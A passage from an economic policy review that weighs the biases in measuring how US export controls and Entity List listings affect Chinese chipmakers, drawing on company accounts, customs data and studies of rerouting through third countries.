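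Stockpiling before a listing makes the listing look more damaging than it was, because the firm's purchases are high beforehand and low afterwards. Chinese chipmakers often had plenty of warning, as Huawei's partner factories did. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding up several years of purchases on each side of the listing. But the comparison firm may be stockpiling too. If CXMT did, comparing YMTC with it would make YMTC's losses look larger. Inventory figures in company accounts reveal little about stockpiled equipment, since they mostly cover materials and unsold goods rather than installed machines.

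Comparing listed firms with unlisted ones removes the effect of new country-wide controls only if those controls affect both groups equally. The October 2022 rules applied to factories making advanced chips, whose owners BIS was also more likely to list. It listed YMTC two months after the rules appeared. Annual accounts cannot separate the two events, so a study that uses them may attribute losses to the listing that the factory rules caused.

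When an unlisted affiliate buys tools for a listed firm, the listed firm's records overstate its loss. The error is larger if the affiliate is one of the comparison firms, because its purchases rise as the listed firm's fall. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see whether listed firms set up new companies to get around the restrictions. Hayakawa and Yang avoided part of this problem by treating every exchange-traded company in a listed firm's group as listed. But some of those companies could still buy American goods freely, which makes the average effect look smaller.

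The wariness that Crosignani and colleagues observed among American suppliers would hide some of a listing's effect, while stockpiling and purchases by affiliates would exaggerate it. These errors do not cancel out predictably, because their relative size probably differs from one chipmaker to the next.

### Customs data by country of origin

Trade statistics cover equipment directly but do not identify the buyer. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports to China of products under US controls with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of uncontrolled chip-industry products.

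After the United States imposed country-wide controls, other suppliers' exports of the affected equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. Exports rose by 139 per cent from the European Union, 94 per cent from Singapore and 65 per cent from Japan, but fell by 38 per cent from Taiwan. Malaysia and South Korea, also in the study, were not among the main sources of the increase, though the South Korean data stop in December 2023, only a month after the last controls began. American equipment exports did not change significantly.

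The 66 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of the controls. It fell to about 37 per cent when the researchers allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products. China was building many factories at the time, and buyers were rushing to order before the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules. The study excluded Entity List measures, so neither figure estimates the effect of listings.

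More recent figures from the data company ISI Markets show that the Netherlands more than doubled its share of China's equipment imports after 2023. That fits the surge in orders for ASML's older DUV machines.

Many sales of chipmaking equipment to China from Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea are lawful, particularly when the buyer is unlisted and makes older chips. A rise in imports from Singapore or Malaysia may look more suspicious because neither country has a toolmaker as well known as ASML or Tokyo Electron, but customs data record where a shipment came from, not who owns the factory that made the equipment. Lam Research makes equipment in Malaysia, and Singapore both manufactures tools and serves as a regional trading hub. South Korea has its own toolmakers, and Samsung and SK Hynix operate large memory factories in China that need equipment.

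The same data can also hide a real violation. The 54 implanters that Applied Materials sent SMIC through South Korea would have looked like ordinary Korean exports, and their value was too small to stand out in a trade worth billions. Customs codes are also too broad to distinguish advanced machines from basic ones of the same type.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used more detailed records to study sanctions on Russia, combining Russian customs data with company accounts, rail shipments and government contracts. Direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55 per cent after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but total imports of those goods fell by only 27 per cent because shipments through third countries made up for roughly half of the direct loss.

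A similar study of Chinese chipmakers would need customs records that name the importer and describe the machine. Albertson and colleagues note that researchers have used Chinese records of individual firms' imports to study a 2007 US rule on exports for military use. A study of chipmakers would also have to trace machines after import, since a machine can enter China lawfully for one factory and end up in another.
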